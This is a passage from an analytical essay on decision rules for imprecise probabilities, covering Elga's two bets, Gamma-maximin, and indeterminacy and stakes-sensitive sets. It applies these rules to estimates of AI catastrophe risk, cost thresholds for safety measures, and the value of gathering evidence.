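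Chandler also lists a more permissive rule, interval dominance, which rejects an option only if its highest expected value is below some rival's lowest. He shows that this rule is too weak, because it can permit an option that is worse than a rival in every state. Suppose one option is worth 2 in the first of two states and 4 in the second, while another is worth 1 and 3 in the same states. If the decision-maker's set includes a function that gives the first state probability 1 and another that gives the second state probability 1, the rule permits the worse option, because its highest expected value of 3 is above the better option's lowest of 2.

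Both E-admissibility and maximality can leave several options permissible. Levi's full theory adds conditions that depend on the person's values. Nau's ranking by distance could also distinguish between the remaining options, but only for a forecaster who can supply the confidence weights it requires.

### Elga's two bets

Elga argues that no acceptable rule exists. Suppose a person's probability for rain tomorrow ranges from 0.1 to 0.8, and someone offers her two bets, one right after the other. She knows about both in advance, cares only about money, and will learn nothing about the weather between the two.

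| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Bet against rain | −$10 | +$15 |
| Bet on rain | +$15 | −$10 |
| Both bets | +$5 | +$5 |
| Neither bet | $0 | $0 |

If she had a single probability p for rain, the bet against rain would be worth 15 − 25p dollars, which is positive when p is below 0.6. The bet on rain would be worth 25p − 10 dollars, which is positive when p is above 0.4. Every probability is below 0.6 or above 0.4, so she would always accept at least one bet.

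With her range, the bet against rain is worth anything from −$5 to $12.50, and the bet on rain anything from −$7.50 to $10. If she considers each bet separately, E-admissibility and maximality permit her to refuse it. She may therefore refuse both and get nothing, although accepting both would guarantee her $5. Elga thinks no perfectly rational person would do this. He admits he has no further argument for that premise and asks the reader to imagine someone refusing both.

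A rule could avoid the problem by fixing an exact price for every bet. For a simple bet on rain, Hurwicz's criterion with equal weights uses the midpoint of the probability range, 0.45, so a ticket that pays $100 if it rains is worth exactly $45. Elga objects that evidence too unspecific to justify a probability of exactly 0.45 can't justify a price of exactly $45 either.

He also considers the idea that acting narrows a person's range of probabilities. On this view, refusing the bet against rain discards every probability below 0.6, so she then has to accept the bet on rain. But this would require someone who put on a poncho to become more confident of rain, although her choice of clothes is no evidence about the weather.

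### Looking ahead

Elga at first included a version of Gamma-maximin among the rules that permit the agent to refuse both bets. He withdrew this claim in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012) and credited Teddy Seidenfeld, Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich with the correction. Mahtani sets out the calculation in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour* (2016). The table gives the agent's lowest expected total when she reaches the bet on rain.

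| What she did with the bet against rain | If she now accepts the bet on rain | If she now refuses it |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted it | $5 | −$5 |
| Refused it | −$7.50 | $0 |

Someone who follows Gamma-maximin will accept the bet on rain if she already holds the bet against it, because holding both removes all her risk. If she has refused the bet against rain, she will refuse the bet on rain too. She can predict this from the start, so her first decision is a choice between a certain $5 and nothing. She therefore accepts both bets.

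Chandler proves that this works for any range, as long as she is sure she will later follow the rule, remember what she did and keep the same range for rain. He also proves that E-admissibility, maximality and interval dominance can still permit both refusals under the same conditions. These rules may leave her later choice open, so she can't always predict it.

Elga's remaining objection to Gamma-maximin is that it sometimes requires people to pay to avoid information. This could happen to the forecaster whose probability of catastrophe would widen from exactly 0.26 to a range of 0.2 to 0.8 on any news about an AI treaty. Suppose that tomorrow she can buy a ticket for 0.23 that pays 1 if catastrophe occurs. If she hears nothing tonight, she will buy it for an expected gain of 0.03. If she hears whether governments signed the treaty, her lowest expected gain will be −0.03 and she will refuse.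 She would therefore pay up to 0.03 tonight not to hear the news. This seems a serious drawback for people who want to learn about AI risk, though it arises only when they expect the news to widen their range.

Mahtani raises a different objection, that people with imprecise credences bet unpredictably. Someone whose credence in rain ranges from 0.1 to 0.8 will reliably buy a ticket that pays $1 if it rains for 5 cents and reliably refuse it at 90 cents. At 45 cents she may decide on a whim, and she might answer differently if asked again five minutes later. Because she can't predict how she will respond to the bet, she can't look ahead in the way that the defence of Gamma-maximin requires.

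This objection counts against Gamma-maximin as a description of people with vague opinions. It is weaker against a forecaster who deliberately adopts the rule and applies it to a set of probability functions she has written down, because she can calculate in advance what she will choose later. She would have stable but different buying and selling prices, paying at most 10 cents for the ticket and selling it for no less than 80 cents.

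### Choosing whole plans

The person with the two bets could instead decide about both at the start. She then has four plans to compare, and refusing both bets is never the best of them.

| Plan | Expected value if P(rain) = 0.1 | Expected value if P(rain) = 0.8 | Best when P(rain) is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the bet against rain | $12.50 | −$5 | Below 0.4 |
| Both bets | $5 | $5 | Between 0.4 and 0.6 |
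| Only the bet on rain | −$7.50 | $10 | Above 0.6 |
| Neither bet | $0 | $0 | Never |

Applied to plans, E-admissibility permits the first three and excludes the last. She keeps some freedom, but can't throw away the certain $5.

In *Decision making with imprecise probabilities*, Weatherson argues that every earlier proposal for choosing with a set of functions is incoherent, and offers an alternative he considers more modest. Elga calls this alternative Caprice and adapts from it one of the proposals he argues against. In Mahtani's formulation of that proposal, a person's choices in a sequence must all maximise expected value on the same function in her set. Each refusal passes this test on its own, but the pair fails because the two refusals don't both maximise expected value on any single function.

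Elga objects by comparing two situations for Sally, who cares only about money. In the first, she has refused the bet against rain and is now considering the bet on rain. In the second, she was only ever offered the bet on rain. Her beliefs and the amounts she can win or lose are the same in both, yet the proposal criticises her for refusing the bet on rain in the first situation but not in the second. If someone says that she is breaking her plan, Elga replies that a rule against breaking plans is no more plausible than a rule against breaking mirrors unless she has some reason to care.

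Defenders of "resolute choice" answer that people who keep their plans satisfy their desires better than people who don't. This is clearly true here, since Sally gives up a certain $5 by refusing both bets. But the fact that a policy is beneficial doesn't explain why she should follow it on an occasion when she would lose nothing by breaking it.

Chandler's analysis gives her a partial defence. She never gets to choose directly between "both" and "neither", so she never takes an option when a certainly better one is available. If she makes a mistake, it lies only in how her two choices combine.

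Supporters of whole plans also need to explain which choices belong together. If a plan covers everything a person ever does, she must act as though she had a single probability function all her life, and her range loses most of its practical effect. If it covers only bets offered a minute apart, a bookmaker can get around the requirement by offering the second bet an hour later. Mahtani suggests that defenders could limit the requirement to actions that a person sees as parts of one larger action. That would cover Elga's two bets, but the boundary would then depend on how she thinks about her choices.

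A simpler reply is to deny that refusing both bets is irrational. Bradley and Steele (*Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, 2014) argue that Elga's assumptions are too strong, and defend rules that permit both refusals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy endorses their point that Elga's argument, if it worked, would also show that any two goods are comparable. It adds that even if every decision rule failed, a set of probabilities could still be the right way to represent suspended judgment. This defends believing in a range, but someone who has missed a guaranteed $5 by refusing both bets may reasonably want more guidance than a rule that merely permits the refusals.

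### When it is indeterminate what she may do

In *A Decision Theory for Imprecise Probabilities*, Susanna Rinard (2015) rejects the assumption that every action must be either permissible or impermissible. Rinard borrows from supervaluationism, a theory of vague language on which a claim about a borderline case is definitely true only if it is true on every acceptable way of making the vague words precise. Rinard treats the functions in a set as ways of making a person's beliefs precise. An action is determinately permissible if every function permits it and determinately impermissible if every function forbids it. If the functions disagree, it is indeterminate whether the person may do it.

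In the three-option example, the fixed payment is determinately impermissible, and the status of each ticket is indeterminate. In Elga's example, refusing the bet against rain is impermissible according to any function that gives rain a probability below 0.6, and refusing the bet on rain is impermissible according to any function that gives rain a probability above 0.4. Someone who refuses both bets has therefore determinately made a mistake, but it may be indeterminate which refusal was the mistake. This explains why refusing both bets looks wrong when neither refusal looks wrong on its own.

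The theory is less helpful before the choice. The forecaster with the two tickets learns that she shouldn't take the fixed payment, but she can't work out which ticket to take from "it is indeterminate whether you may". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports a 2019 argument by Bradley that Rinard's theory has trouble with a version of Ellsberg's urn. The reason is clear from the original version, where many people prefer a bet on red to one on black, but a bet on "black or yellow" to one on "red or yellow". Under every function except the one that gives black exactly 1/3, one of those choices is wrong. Anyone who adopted sets of probabilities partly to defend both choices would lose most of that defence.

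In *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, Williams (2014) asks what people should do when the facts themselves are unsettled. In one example, Alpha is about to enter a machine that will alter him so much that it is indeterminate whether Omega, the person who comes out, is Alpha. Alpha cares only about himself. A broker offers him an investment that will make Omega rich, but he could instead spend the money on a party now.

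| | If Alpha is Omega | If Alpha is not Omega |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | +100 | −100 |
| Spend the money now | +10 | −90 |

If Alpha had a 50% chance of surviving, investing would be worth 0 on average and spending the money would be worth −40, so he should invest. If it is instead indeterminate whether he survives, he has no weights for the two outcomes. Williams explores the view that Alpha may then invest on one occasion and refuse on another, even though nothing relevant has changed. Williams links dispositions to act this way to two decision rules, Caprice and Randomize.

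Inconstant choices are open to Elga's objection, and Williams develops two answers to it. In the first, Alpha stays undecided but keeps track of his past actions so that later ones don't conflict with them. In the second, which Williams calls "mind-making", Alpha arbitrarily forms a real judgment when he has to act.

Mind-making is easier to accept for Alpha than for a forecaster of AI catastrophe. If there is no settled fact about whether Alpha is Omega, he can't get it wrong by making up his mind. But a catastrophe will either happen by the date or not, so a forecaster who arbitrarily decides to treat it as unlikely could be badly mistaken. She would also bring back the false precision she wanted to avoid. Keeping track of her past actions avoids that problem, but she still needs to know which ones should constrain her now. Neither approach gives her a reason to make one initial choice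 rather than another.

### A wider set for higher stakes

Brian Hill, a decision theorist, makes the size of the set depend on the stakes. In his proposal, a person has a series of nested sets. The smallest set uses all her judgments, including those she holds with little confidence. Larger sets use only those she holds with more confidence, so they rule out fewer functions. She uses a small set for minor decisions and moves to larger ones as the stakes rise, at a rate that reflects her caution. She then applies a rule such as Gamma-maximin to that set.

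Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin had proposed a similar theory in 1982. As Elga describes it, every function has a degree of "epistemic reliability", and a person applies Gamma-maximin only to the functions that are reliable enough. Hill's proposal ties the required level of confidence to the stakes.

The original forecaster can build a nested series from her three judgments. If at most one of them is wrong, P(D) is between 0.10 and 0.15, and if two may be wrong, it is between 0 and 0.5. Suppose she is offered a deal in which she gains 1 if there is no catastrophe and loses 4 if there is one. Its expected value is 1 − 5 × P(D), which is at least 0.25 on the narrow range but can be as low as −1.5 on the wide one. If she uses the narrow range for small deals and applies Gamma-maximin, she accepts. If both payoffs are multiplied by 1,000, she may have to use the wide range and refuse. If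 she used the same set for every deal, multiplying every payoff by the same amount would never change her choice under any of the four rules.

Hill's proposal fits the way people often treat their own judgments. A forecaster might rely on a rough guess in a friendly wager but not when her savings depend on it, even though she has learned nothing new in between. The proposal allows this without requiring her beliefs to change.

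It also weakens Elga's argument. E-admissibility permits her to refuse both of his bets only if her range extends down to 0.4 and up to 0.6. She might use a narrower range for bets of $10 and $15, but her range could be wide enough if millions of dollars were at stake.

The main difficulty is deciding what counts as one decision. A thousand copies of the small deal, all depending on the same catastrophe, add up to the large one. If the forecaster treats each copy as minor, she will accept them one by one and end up with a package she would have refused. She can avoid this by counting the stakes of the whole series, but then she needs to know which decisions form a series, a question that defenders of whole plans must also answer. She must also choose her level of caution, which her probabilities don't determine.

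### Worst-case choice in learning systems

Two papers from 2026 test worst-case choice in machine learning systems. Their experiments are small, but they show possible benefits and drawbacks of using a worst-case rule.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) compares simulated agents that chose between two levers. One lever gave a reward 70% of the time and the other 30%. In a "risky" world, the 70% lever could also make the agent lose 1,000. One agent, built on a theory called infra-Bayesianism, assigned no probability to its world being risky and chose by the worst case. The Bayesian agents started with a single probability of being in a risky world and maximised expected reward.

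| Share of worlds that were risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Worst-case | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, starting at 0.99 | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, starting at 0.01 | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Worst-case | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, starting at 0.01 | 1.5% | 0.4 |

Regret is the expected reward an agent loses by not following the best possible policy for its world. The worst-case agent did far better than a Bayesian agent with a badly wrong starting probability, and exactly matched one with the right starting probability. In mostly safe worlds, it avoided the rare catastrophes but had about a hundred times the median regret. The experiment therefore supports the worst-case rule for someone who might be badly wrong about how dangerous her world is, but not for someone with good reason to think it is safe.

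In another test, the agent knew only that the first lever paid between 30% and 70% of the time and the second between 40% and 80%. It always pulled the second lever, and would have continued to do so even if the first repeatedly paid more. Aryal and colleagues defend this because an adversary could be making the first lever look attractive. They acknowledge that a Bayesian agent that spread its probability evenly over the possibilities would also have chosen the second lever.

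The infra-Bayesian agent also updates differently from the forecaster. When an observation rules out some outcomes, the agent's update records the value its policy would have earned in them, so that its later choices stay consistent with its original evaluation. This method is mathematically related to choosing whole plans, and it avoids some of the reversals that occur when a person conditions every probability function on the observation and then applies Gamma-maximin again.

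*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026) uses sets of probabilities whose width depends on the available data. In one task, a simulated car can take a short route through hazards or a longer, safe one. The short route is better on average, but about 27% of drives along it end in a crash. The paper compares two cautious agents that focus on the worst outcomes instead of the average. One uses a single estimate of the crash probability, while the other applies Gamma-maximin to a range of probabilities.

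The agent with the single estimate drove into the hazards when it had few observations of them, because if it had seen no crashes, it estimated the probability of a crash as 0. The agent with the range never crashed, because a few safe trips couldn't rule out a high crash probability. But it missed out on the short route's better average reward. In separate tests on medical images, the same approach usually reduced the largest losses while giving up little average accuracy.

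The driving result is good evidence that a range can protect against overconfidence when data are scarce. But the car's range was wide because it had few observations, whereas the forecaster's range of 0.10 to 0.15 comes from a conflict between her judgments.

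## Whether the ranges settle decisions about AI risk

Whether the forecaster's functions agree on a decision about AI risk depends on its costs as well as on her probabilities. Suppose a measure costs C and removes a share r of the probability of a catastrophe, which would be a loss of L. If the probability of catastrophe is p, the measure prevents an expected loss of r × p × L. It is worth taking if this is more than C, which gives a threshold for p:

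p > C / (rL).

As an illustration, suppose the loss is 100 and a measure halves the risk, with costs and losses on the same scale. If the measure costs 1, the threshold is 1 / (0.5 × 100) = 0.02. The forecaster's whole range for P(D), 0.10 to 0.15, is above that, so she should take the measure. If it costs 6, the threshold is 0.12, and the measure is worth taking at 0.15 but not at 0.10. If it costs 8, the threshold is 0.16, which is above her whole range, so she should refuse it.

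So whether a range settles a decision depends on its position as well as its width. When the measure costs 1, a range from 0.10 to 0.60 settles the choice even though it is ten times as wide as hers, while a much narrower range from 0.015 to 0.025 does not.

### Comparing options within each function

The threshold assumes that the measure removes the same share of the risk on every function. If the share varies, she has to compare the risk with and without the measure on each function. The table gives two examples, using one function on which P(D) is 0.10 if nobody acts and another on which it is 0.15.

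| | P(D) on the 0.10 function | P(D) on the 0.15 function | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| No measure | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.10 to 0.15 |
| Compulsory safety tests | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.08 to 0.12 |
| A pause by the most careful companies | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.09 to 0.14 |

Safety tests cut the risk by a fifth on every probability function in the set, so they are worth having at any cost below 2. The ranges alone don't show this, because the range with tests overlaps the range without them. The ranges allow a risk of 0.10 without tests and 0.12 with them, although no single function gives both numbers.

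The ranges make the pause look better than it is. It lowers both ends of the range, but on the 0.10 function it raises the risk by four points, perhaps because less careful companies take the lead. On the 0.15 function it lowers the risk by allowing more time for research. Under gamma-maximin, she should support the pause because its worst case is slightly better, but under maximality she may support or oppose it.

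Probability functions can assign the same P(D) and still support different decisions about a safety measure. Suppose an emergency plan halves the risk and costs 12, but only if powerful AI arrives.

| Repair | Expected cost | Expected loss prevented | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower P(D) | 6 | 5 | −1 |
| Raise P(D given A) | 6 | 7.5 | +1.5 |
| Raise P(A) | 9 | 7.5 | −1.5 |

The last two repairs both put P(D) at 0.15. They differ because the third repair makes her more likely to have to pay. The plan's threshold of 12 / 50 = 0.24 applies to P(D given A), so the range for P(D) can't settle the decision.

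### Is one percent enough?

The LessWrong user harsimony argues in *Precise P(doom) isn't very important for prioritization or strategy* that even a 1% chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe this century would make it the most important existential risk, because nuclear war, pandemics and other risks each seem less likely to cause one. If so, where p(doom) lies between 1% and 99% would change little.

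The forecaster's range passes this test easily. A range that starts at 0 because she dropped an estimate does not, and neither do many published forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, cite a forecasting tournament from late 2022. The median probability of extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, and three quarters of the superforecasters gave 1% or less. Existential catastrophe is broader than extinction, so both groups' estimates of it might be higher, but a 1% threshold is still close to where they disagree.

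A commenter, Dagon, objected that the most important risk may not be the best one to work on, because that also depends on how much anyone can change it. In the formula, a p of 0.01 with an r of 0.5 has the same value as a p of 0.5 with an r of 0.01. harsimony agreed, but added that cutting the risk from 10% to 1% and cutting it from 99% to 90% both make the future ten times as valuable in expectation. Only the second cut does that, by raising the chance of survival from 1% to 10%. The first raises it from 90% to 99%, a factor of 1.1. The two cuts are equally valuable, though, because each removes nine percentage points of risk, which is worth 9 if the loss is 100. If a measure removes a fixed number of points instead of a share, its value doesn't depend on p(doom).

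Carl Shulman, who works on setting priorities, replied that his experience was the opposite. He would rather have robust and widely credible values for p(doom) than billions of dollars for reducing the risk, partly because those values determine whether some actions help or harm. His example is whether to race to build AGI. Suppose a catastrophe is a loss of 100, and racing raises the risk p of an accidental one by a fifth but prevents other losses of 2.5, such as those from a hostile country getting there first. Racing then adds an expected loss of 0.2 × 100 × p, which equals 2.5 when p is 0.125. Racing is therefore the better choice at 0.10 but not at 0.15, although both are far above 1%.

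harsimony answered that a risk above 1% is enough to fix the direction of such decisions, because in a perfect world it would make companies and governments very cautious. But the example involves two dangers, and caution about one makes the other worse.

The argument lacks agreed thresholds. *How should we think about the decision relevance of models estimating p(doom)?*, a question on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks for statements such as "below 2%, race with less concern; above 10%, definitely don't", using made-up numbers, and complains that Shulman didn't supply any. With those numbers, Carlsmith's revision from about 5% to above 10% would have changed the advice. *Cutting AI Safety down to size* does give a threshold, saying that a 5% chance of extinction or catastrophe is more than enough reason to seek a pause and that differences above 5% generally don't affect what to do. The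 forecaster's range is entirely above 5%, while the range of 0 to 12.8% that comes from dropping one of Carlsmith's 40% premises extends to both sides of it.

Another commenter compared humanity to someone heading for a cliff in a car with failed brakes. Whether the driver has one minute or ten days matters a great deal, but the exact chance of dying in the fall matters only if it affects whether he tries to stop. On this view, the forecaster should worry more about whether P(A) is 0.5 or 0.75 than about whether P(D) is 0.10 or 0.15. Her range for P(D) doesn't show which value of P(A) is right.

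### Too unreliable for policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments shouldn't use these probabilities. They argue that a forecaster can justify a number to a sceptic in only three ways. She can extrapolate from similar past events, but they think nothing in the past resembles extinction by AI closely enough. She can derive it from a reliable model, as astronomers partly do for asteroids, but they say no such model exists for technological progress and politics. Or she can offer her own judgment and point to her track record.

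They argue that track records don't help, because scoring hardly penalises people who overestimate rare events. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, with those probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1. The first always reports the true probability, and the second does the same except that he never goes below 1%. They calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show that the first is better on a logarithmic score, and about a trillion on the Brier score.

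This is a good argument against trusting anyone to tell 1% from one in a million. It is weaker against telling 0.10 from 0.15, because that takes hundreds of similar events instead of millions. But their objection about past events still applies to her.

If they are right and none of her three judgments deserves any trust, her range is 0 to 1, which includes every threshold between those values. Unreliability alone therefore doesn't count against the measure that costs 1, but leaves the decision about it open.

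They recommend that governments adopt policies that are compatible with a range of risk estimates and helpful on balance "even if the risk is negligible". If a measure has other benefits worth B, its threshold falls to (C − B) / (rL). A measure that costs 6 and brings 7 in other benefits, for example by preventing ordinary cyberattacks, has a threshold below 0, so it passes on any range. But requiring measures to be helpful even at negligible risk rules out one that costs 1 and has no other benefits, even though it prevents an expected loss of 5 to 7.5 on the forecaster's functions.

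A reader of the essay asked why policies shouldn't also have to help if the risk is high. The reader also asked how Narayanan and Kapoor could be confident that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk if nobody can estimate that risk. They promised to make that argument in a later essay. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, asks which range of estimates Narayanan and Kapoor's policies have to be compatible with. Without an answer, a government can't tell which policies qualify.

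Much of this disagreement is about what to do by default. Suppose someone has a range of 0 to 0.5 and is considering the measure that costs 1. Her expected loss is between 0 and 50 if she does nothing, and between 1 and 26 if she takes the measure, including its cost. With these same probabilities and costs, her choice depends on her decision rule. If she acts only when acting has the lower expected loss under every function, she rejects the measure, because it adds a loss of 1 under the function with P(D) = 0. If she refrains only when refraining has the lower expected loss under every function, she takes it. She also takes it if she compares worst cases.

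Narayanan and Kapoor give a reason for making inaction the default. They argue that a liberal state shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, especially when the burdens fall unevenly, as they would if it restricted the open release of AI models. People who want such restrictions therefore have to justify their probabilities. This is a strong reason to demand more justification for coercive measures, but a weaker reason against paying for safety research. The argument can also be used against AI companies, since the people who would die in a catastrophe could reasonably reject a company's belief that its systems are safe.

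Another reader pointed out that "doing nothing" is hard to define for AI. Forecasters can ask what happens if nobody intervenes to stop an asteroid, but AI companies try to make their systems controllable as part of making a good product, so building AI can't be cleanly separated from reducing its risk. A forecaster's p(doom) therefore already includes a guess about what everyone else will do. Probabilities are still useful here, contrary to the reader's conclusion, because the forecaster only has to compare the world in which a government adopts a particular measure with the world in which it doesn't.

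### When the effects of a measure are unclear

Narayanan and Kapoor also warn about the size of L. Some people count every life that extinction would prevent, which makes L so large that the threshold is almost 0. Any function with P(D) above 0 then favours any measure that reduces the risk, almost regardless of its drawbacks.

Counting the whole future can also have the opposite result, because a measure's indirect effects become huge and very hard to foresee. Mogensen's *Maximal Cluelessness* combines this difficulty with the maximality rule. He concludes that if we take the far future seriously and admit how uncertain we are, no compelling decision theory supports the usual priorities of effective altruists. *Should you go with your best guess?* (DiGiovanni 2025) likewise suggests that indeterminate beliefs might leave us clueless about how our decisions affect the long-term future.

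The formula shows why a more precise estimate of P(D) wouldn't help. Suppose the forecaster knows that P(D) is exactly 0.12, but a measure might remove half the risk or increase it by a tenth. The measure is then worth between −1.2 and +6 before she pays for it. If it also has indirect effects worth between −20 and +20, its total value ranges from −21.2 to +26. Maximality permits her to adopt the measure or do nothing, without favoring either.

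How far this reaches depends on the measure. The compulsory tests helped on both functions, so their value is not indeterminate for someone who cares only about D. It becomes indeterminate when she adds consequences that her functions don't cover. *The Train to Arbitraryland* objects that it is unclear where a person's understanding becomes too coarse for her to trust her best guess. That objection is fair, but it doesn't show that she can trust her best guess in decisions about the far future. *Beyond intervention and inaction* accepts all of DiGiovanni's premises but rejects his conclusion, arguing that he considers only intervening and doing nothing and overlooks another category of action.

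Lewis (2023) notes in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility* that Hilary Greaves suggests imprecise credences only as an alternative to the standard approach, while Mogensen recommends them more strongly. People who keep precise credences can still call them fragile, meaning that further evidence could easily change them. They then have an answer now, as well as a reason to look for more evidence.

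### Cost-benefit analysis with ranges of risk

A government that counts only people alive today avoids most of this difficulty. Jones (2025) does the calculation on that basis in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research. US agencies routinely value an average American life at about $10 million when they set safety policy. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual GDP per person.

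Jones then allows for the possibility that the money achieves little. In the central case, the risk is 1% over ten years, spending can remove at most half of it, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP each year. That share falls to 8.3% if the risk is 0.5% and rises to 23.2% if the risk is 2%.

Spending nothing is best if the risk is below a certain threshold. With the other inputs at their central values, that threshold is about a third of 1% by Jones's approximation and about a quarter of 1% by the exact formula. The forecaster's range of 10% to 15% is far above both, although her date may be more than ten years away.

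Because the inputs are so uncertain, Jones also ran the model ten million times with values drawn at random. The risk could range from 0 to 2%, and the removable share could range from none to all of it.

| Range for the risk | Average best spending | Runs in which the best spending is zero | Runs in which it is at least 1% of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2% | 8.1% of GDP | 33.1% | 65.1% |
| 0 to 10% | 20.7% of GDP | 12.8% | 86.5% |

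Jones concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most cases. "Most" here depends on treating every value in each range as equally likely. Without those weights, the range of 0 to 2% shows only that the best spending could be nothing or more than 23% of GDP. Spending nothing is best in a third of the runs, so a rule that requires spending to be justified under every probability function would not support the 1%. Jones's result is therefore evidence for a large budget only if uniform weights fairly summarise what people know.

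The threshold can also vary as much as the probability. In slides from November, Jones (2025) asks what one-time risk of killing everyone would be acceptable in return for much faster economic growth. The answer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. With logarithmic utility, where doubling consumption adds the same amount of welfare however rich people are, the acceptable risk is 33%. If extra consumption loses its value faster, the acceptable risk falls to 2% or less. If AI would also halve death rates, the acceptable risk is about 25% even when extra consumption loses its value quickly.

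The forecaster's range is above the 2% limit and below the other two. In each case, all her probability functions fall on the same side of the limit. The decision still changes because the limits come from different values and hopes for medicine. This may explain a remark that Narayanan and Kapoor found baffling. Lina Khan, as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. They thought that number was about a thousand times too high for the label, but it would be good news to someone who would accept a 33% risk.

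### When to gather evidence first

Further evidence helps with a decision only if it could change that decision. When the measure costs 1, it is worth taking under all the forecaster's probability functions, so finding out whether P(D) should be 0.10 or 0.15 is worth nothing for that choice. When it costs 6, taking it loses 1 if 0.10 is right and gains 1.5 if 0.15 is right, so a study that established for certain which value to use could save her from a mistake.

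The value of the study depends on how likely each answer is, and she has no weights for them. But she can calculate the most it could be worth. If taking the measure would lose a on one answer and gain b on the other, the maximum is

ab / (a + b),

which here is 1 × 1.5 / 2.5 = 0.6. It occurs when 0.15 has a 40% chance of being right, because taking and refusing the measure are then equally good in advance. She should refuse to pay more than 0.6 for the study whatever weights she might adopt. If each unit stood for $1 trillion, that limit would be $600 billion, so Shulman's willingness to give up billions isn't extravagant.

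The same formula can help decide what to study. The pause by careful companies loses 4 on one of her functions and gains 6 on the other, so finding out which function is right is worth up to 2.4, four times as much. This supports advice Bates gave funders, according to *How should we think about the decision relevance of models estimating p(doom)?*. He wanted them to spend much more on finding out whether the risk is high or low, and to prepare a strategy for each case instead of one for a middling risk. He also wanted them to move money from estimating the overall risk to narrower questions, such as whether humanity could stop an AI that already had substantial resources.

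Real studies will fall short of these upper limits. Narayanan and Kapoor quote the organisers of the 2022 tournament, who found that few people changed their minds even when others had a financial incentive to persuade them. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather have forecasters predict milestones, such as AI's effects on jobs, where forecasters can build track records.

*A case for nuanced risk assessment* replies that probabilities let people say in advance what would change their minds. In its example, someone gives existential catastrophe from AI a probability of one in a million, and would raise this to one in a thousand after an AI-enabled cyberattack that shut down the US power grid for a day. She gives such an attack a probability of 1%. Those last two figures imply a probability of catastrophe of at least 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000. This is ten times her original figure, so her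 three numbers are inconsistent, as the forecaster's are. The slip is easy to find because the post calls the change a tenfold update, which would take her to only one in 100,000 after the attack and would be coherent.

The post's better example is Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Metaculus forecasters put its probability at 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% on 28 January and 70% on 11 February. Anyone who had decided to leave Kyiv once the forecast passed 50% would have had thirteen days to get out before the invasion.

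The forecaster can make a plan of this kind for the measure that costs 6. She could wait and pay for it only if powerful AI arrives, because her range for D would then rise to between 0.20 and 0.30, above the measure's threshold of 0.12.

| Repair | Net value of acting now | Net value of acting only if A happens |
|---|---|---|
| Lower P(D) | −1 | +2 |
| Raise P(D given A) | +1.5 | +4.5 |
| Raise P(A) | +1.5 | +3 |

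Under every repair, waiting is better than acting now or never acting, so she doesn't need weights or a rule for disagreements. The table assumes that the measure works as well after powerful AI arrives as before. If waiting reduces the share of the risk that the measure removes from 50% to below 40%, acting now is better under the third repair, and her functions disagree again. Waiting is no use for a measure that takes years to prepare, such as safety research, if a catastrophe could follow soon after powerful AI arrives.
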